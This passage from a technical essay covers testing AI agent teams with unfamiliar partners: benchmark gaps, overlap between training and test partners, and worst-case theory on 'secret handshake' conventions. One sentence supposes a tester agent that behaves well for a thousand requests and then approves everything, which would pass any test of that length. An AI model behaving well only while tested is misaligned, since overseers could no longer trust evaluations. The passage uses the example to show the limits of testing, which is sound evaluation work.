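ZSC-Eval's own summary has this weakness because it averages only the middle half of the ratios, which makes the figure stable but drops the worst quarter of partners. If eight partners gave ratios of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.10, the summary would be 0.84, the ordinary mean 0.69 and the worst case 0.10. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the range of the middle half as well, but that leaves out the same partners, so a company that can't choose its partners needs the lowest ratio.

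The lowest of many noisy scores is partly due to bad luck, though, so the developer should test the worst partner again on new requests. If it still scores lowest, its transcripts are the best place to look for a broken convention.

### What the existing suites leave untested

| Suite | Changes it tests | Changes it does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | Unfamiliar agents, as a minority or a majority | A new game, a new team size within a game, messages in ordinary language |
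| ZSC-Eval | Partners with different preferences and levels of skill | New roles, new communication links, partners that are language models |
| Human-AI coordination challenge | Stand-ins for players from one human community | Teams of four or five, other conventions, variants of the rules |
| Concordia contest | Unfamiliar agents and scenarios | Jointly trained weights, a contestant's own choice of model |
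| TeamGym | Who holds which facts, who speaks when, a new decision maker, larger teams | Trained agents in conversation with newcomers, or under a new communication structure |

None of the five replaces members of a jointly trained team of language models while the team is working. For now, a developer who wants to claim that a team can handle such replacements has to build the test. TeamGym's problems would be a convenient base, because they show whether a failed team lacked a fact or had it and ignored it.

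### When test partners resemble training partners

Researchers who design both a training method and its test partners may give them the same habits without noticing. Wang and colleagues make this objection to earlier work, in which training and test partners often came from the same procedure. It also applies to ZSC-Eval, because HSP, one of the methods it ranks, trains with partners that have hidden preferences, and the toolkit's test partners have similar preferences. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranked second with these test partners and third with people. A difference of one place among five methods is weak evidence that the similarity helped HSP, especially since HSP also ranked second with imitations of human players. Even so, developers should not use partners like these to compare HSP with methods that trained differently.

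Keeping the partners secret, as the Hanabi challenge does, stops developers from tuning an agent to them but does not make the partners more varied. A contest goes further because rival groups supply the partners in the final, though groups that read the same papers and build on the same language model may still produce similar agents. To address this, Wang and colleagues define partners by the events they aim for rather than by how they were trained. They concede that the designer has to choose these events by hand and may miss some that matter in use.

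A developer can also measure how much resemblance to the training partners matters by testing with partners that are less and less like them: agents trained from another random seed, agents trained with another algorithm, another company's model (as in SRPO's test with an untrained Llama) and finally people. If the best-response ratio falls at every step, it will probably fall again with the partners met in use. The objection is much weaker if the ratio stays level across all four.

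### What no test can promise

A tester that works properly for a thousand requests and then approves everything would pass any test of a thousand requests. Since a partner may behave arbitrarily, a guarantee needs assumptions about the population of partners. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, examined how much two reasonable assumptions can guarantee. In their setting, two agents play a simple game repeatedly, and each has a private type that determines its payoffs.

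- **Consistency:** whatever its partner does, an agent earns nearly as much as the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual moves.
- **Compatibility:** any two members of the population do nearly as well together as in some efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

Even together, these do not guarantee that an outsider can cooperate on first meeting. The proof uses a population with a secret handshake. Members signal their types to each other with k opening moves, and they cooperate only if the opening is correct. With N possible moves, an outsider guesses the handshake with probability 1/Nᵏ. If there are four possible moves and the handshake is three moves long, the outsider fails 63 times in 64. After a failed handshake, the partner protects its own payoff and may never reveal its preferences.

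Watching members work with each other helps, but the outsider may have to watch for a long time. Two agents can produce N²ᵏ different openings. If the outsider has seen M of them and all are equally likely, it fails with probability

(1 − 1/Nᵏ) × (1 − M/N²ᵏ)

In the example there are 4,096 openings, and the outsider has to see about 3,680 of them to bring its failure rate down to 10%. (The bound printed in the paper divides by N − 1 where this formula gives Nᵏ − 1, and would require more openings than exist.)

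Consistent partners make the rest of the interaction easier. Loftin and colleagues' outsider copies the members only until it knows its partner's type and the pair has reached a good pattern of play. It then commits to a fixed strategy, chosen so that a partner pursuing its own payoff will do at least as well as before. The number of observations needed grows with N²⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾, where N is the number of possible moves and t is the number of steps the outsider has to copy. With two possible moves, this factor is about 1,000 for four steps and over 4 trillion for twenty, so copying for fewer steps greatly reduces the observations needed.

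Consistency and compatibility are both necessary assumptions. Without consistency, a partner may punish a single mistake for the rest of the game, so the outsider has to copy a member perfectly to the end. Even unlimited observations may not be enough without compatibility, because the members may cooperate badly among themselves.

These are worst cases in two-player games, and language models trained on similar text may have fewer private conventions. The worst cases are still a reason to ask another company, before connecting its agents to a trained team, for records of those agents working with each other and a trial in which their usual approach stops working. The records would reveal the agents' conventions, and the trial would show whether they adjust.

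A developer can get a more practical guarantee by drawing test partners at random from the population that the team will meet. If the developer draws 30 partners and none of them brings the team below the agreed score, then with 95% confidence, at most about 10% of that population would do so. Thirty copies of one model do not count as thirty draws from a population of different models, and the guarantee no longer holds when a supplier releases a new version.
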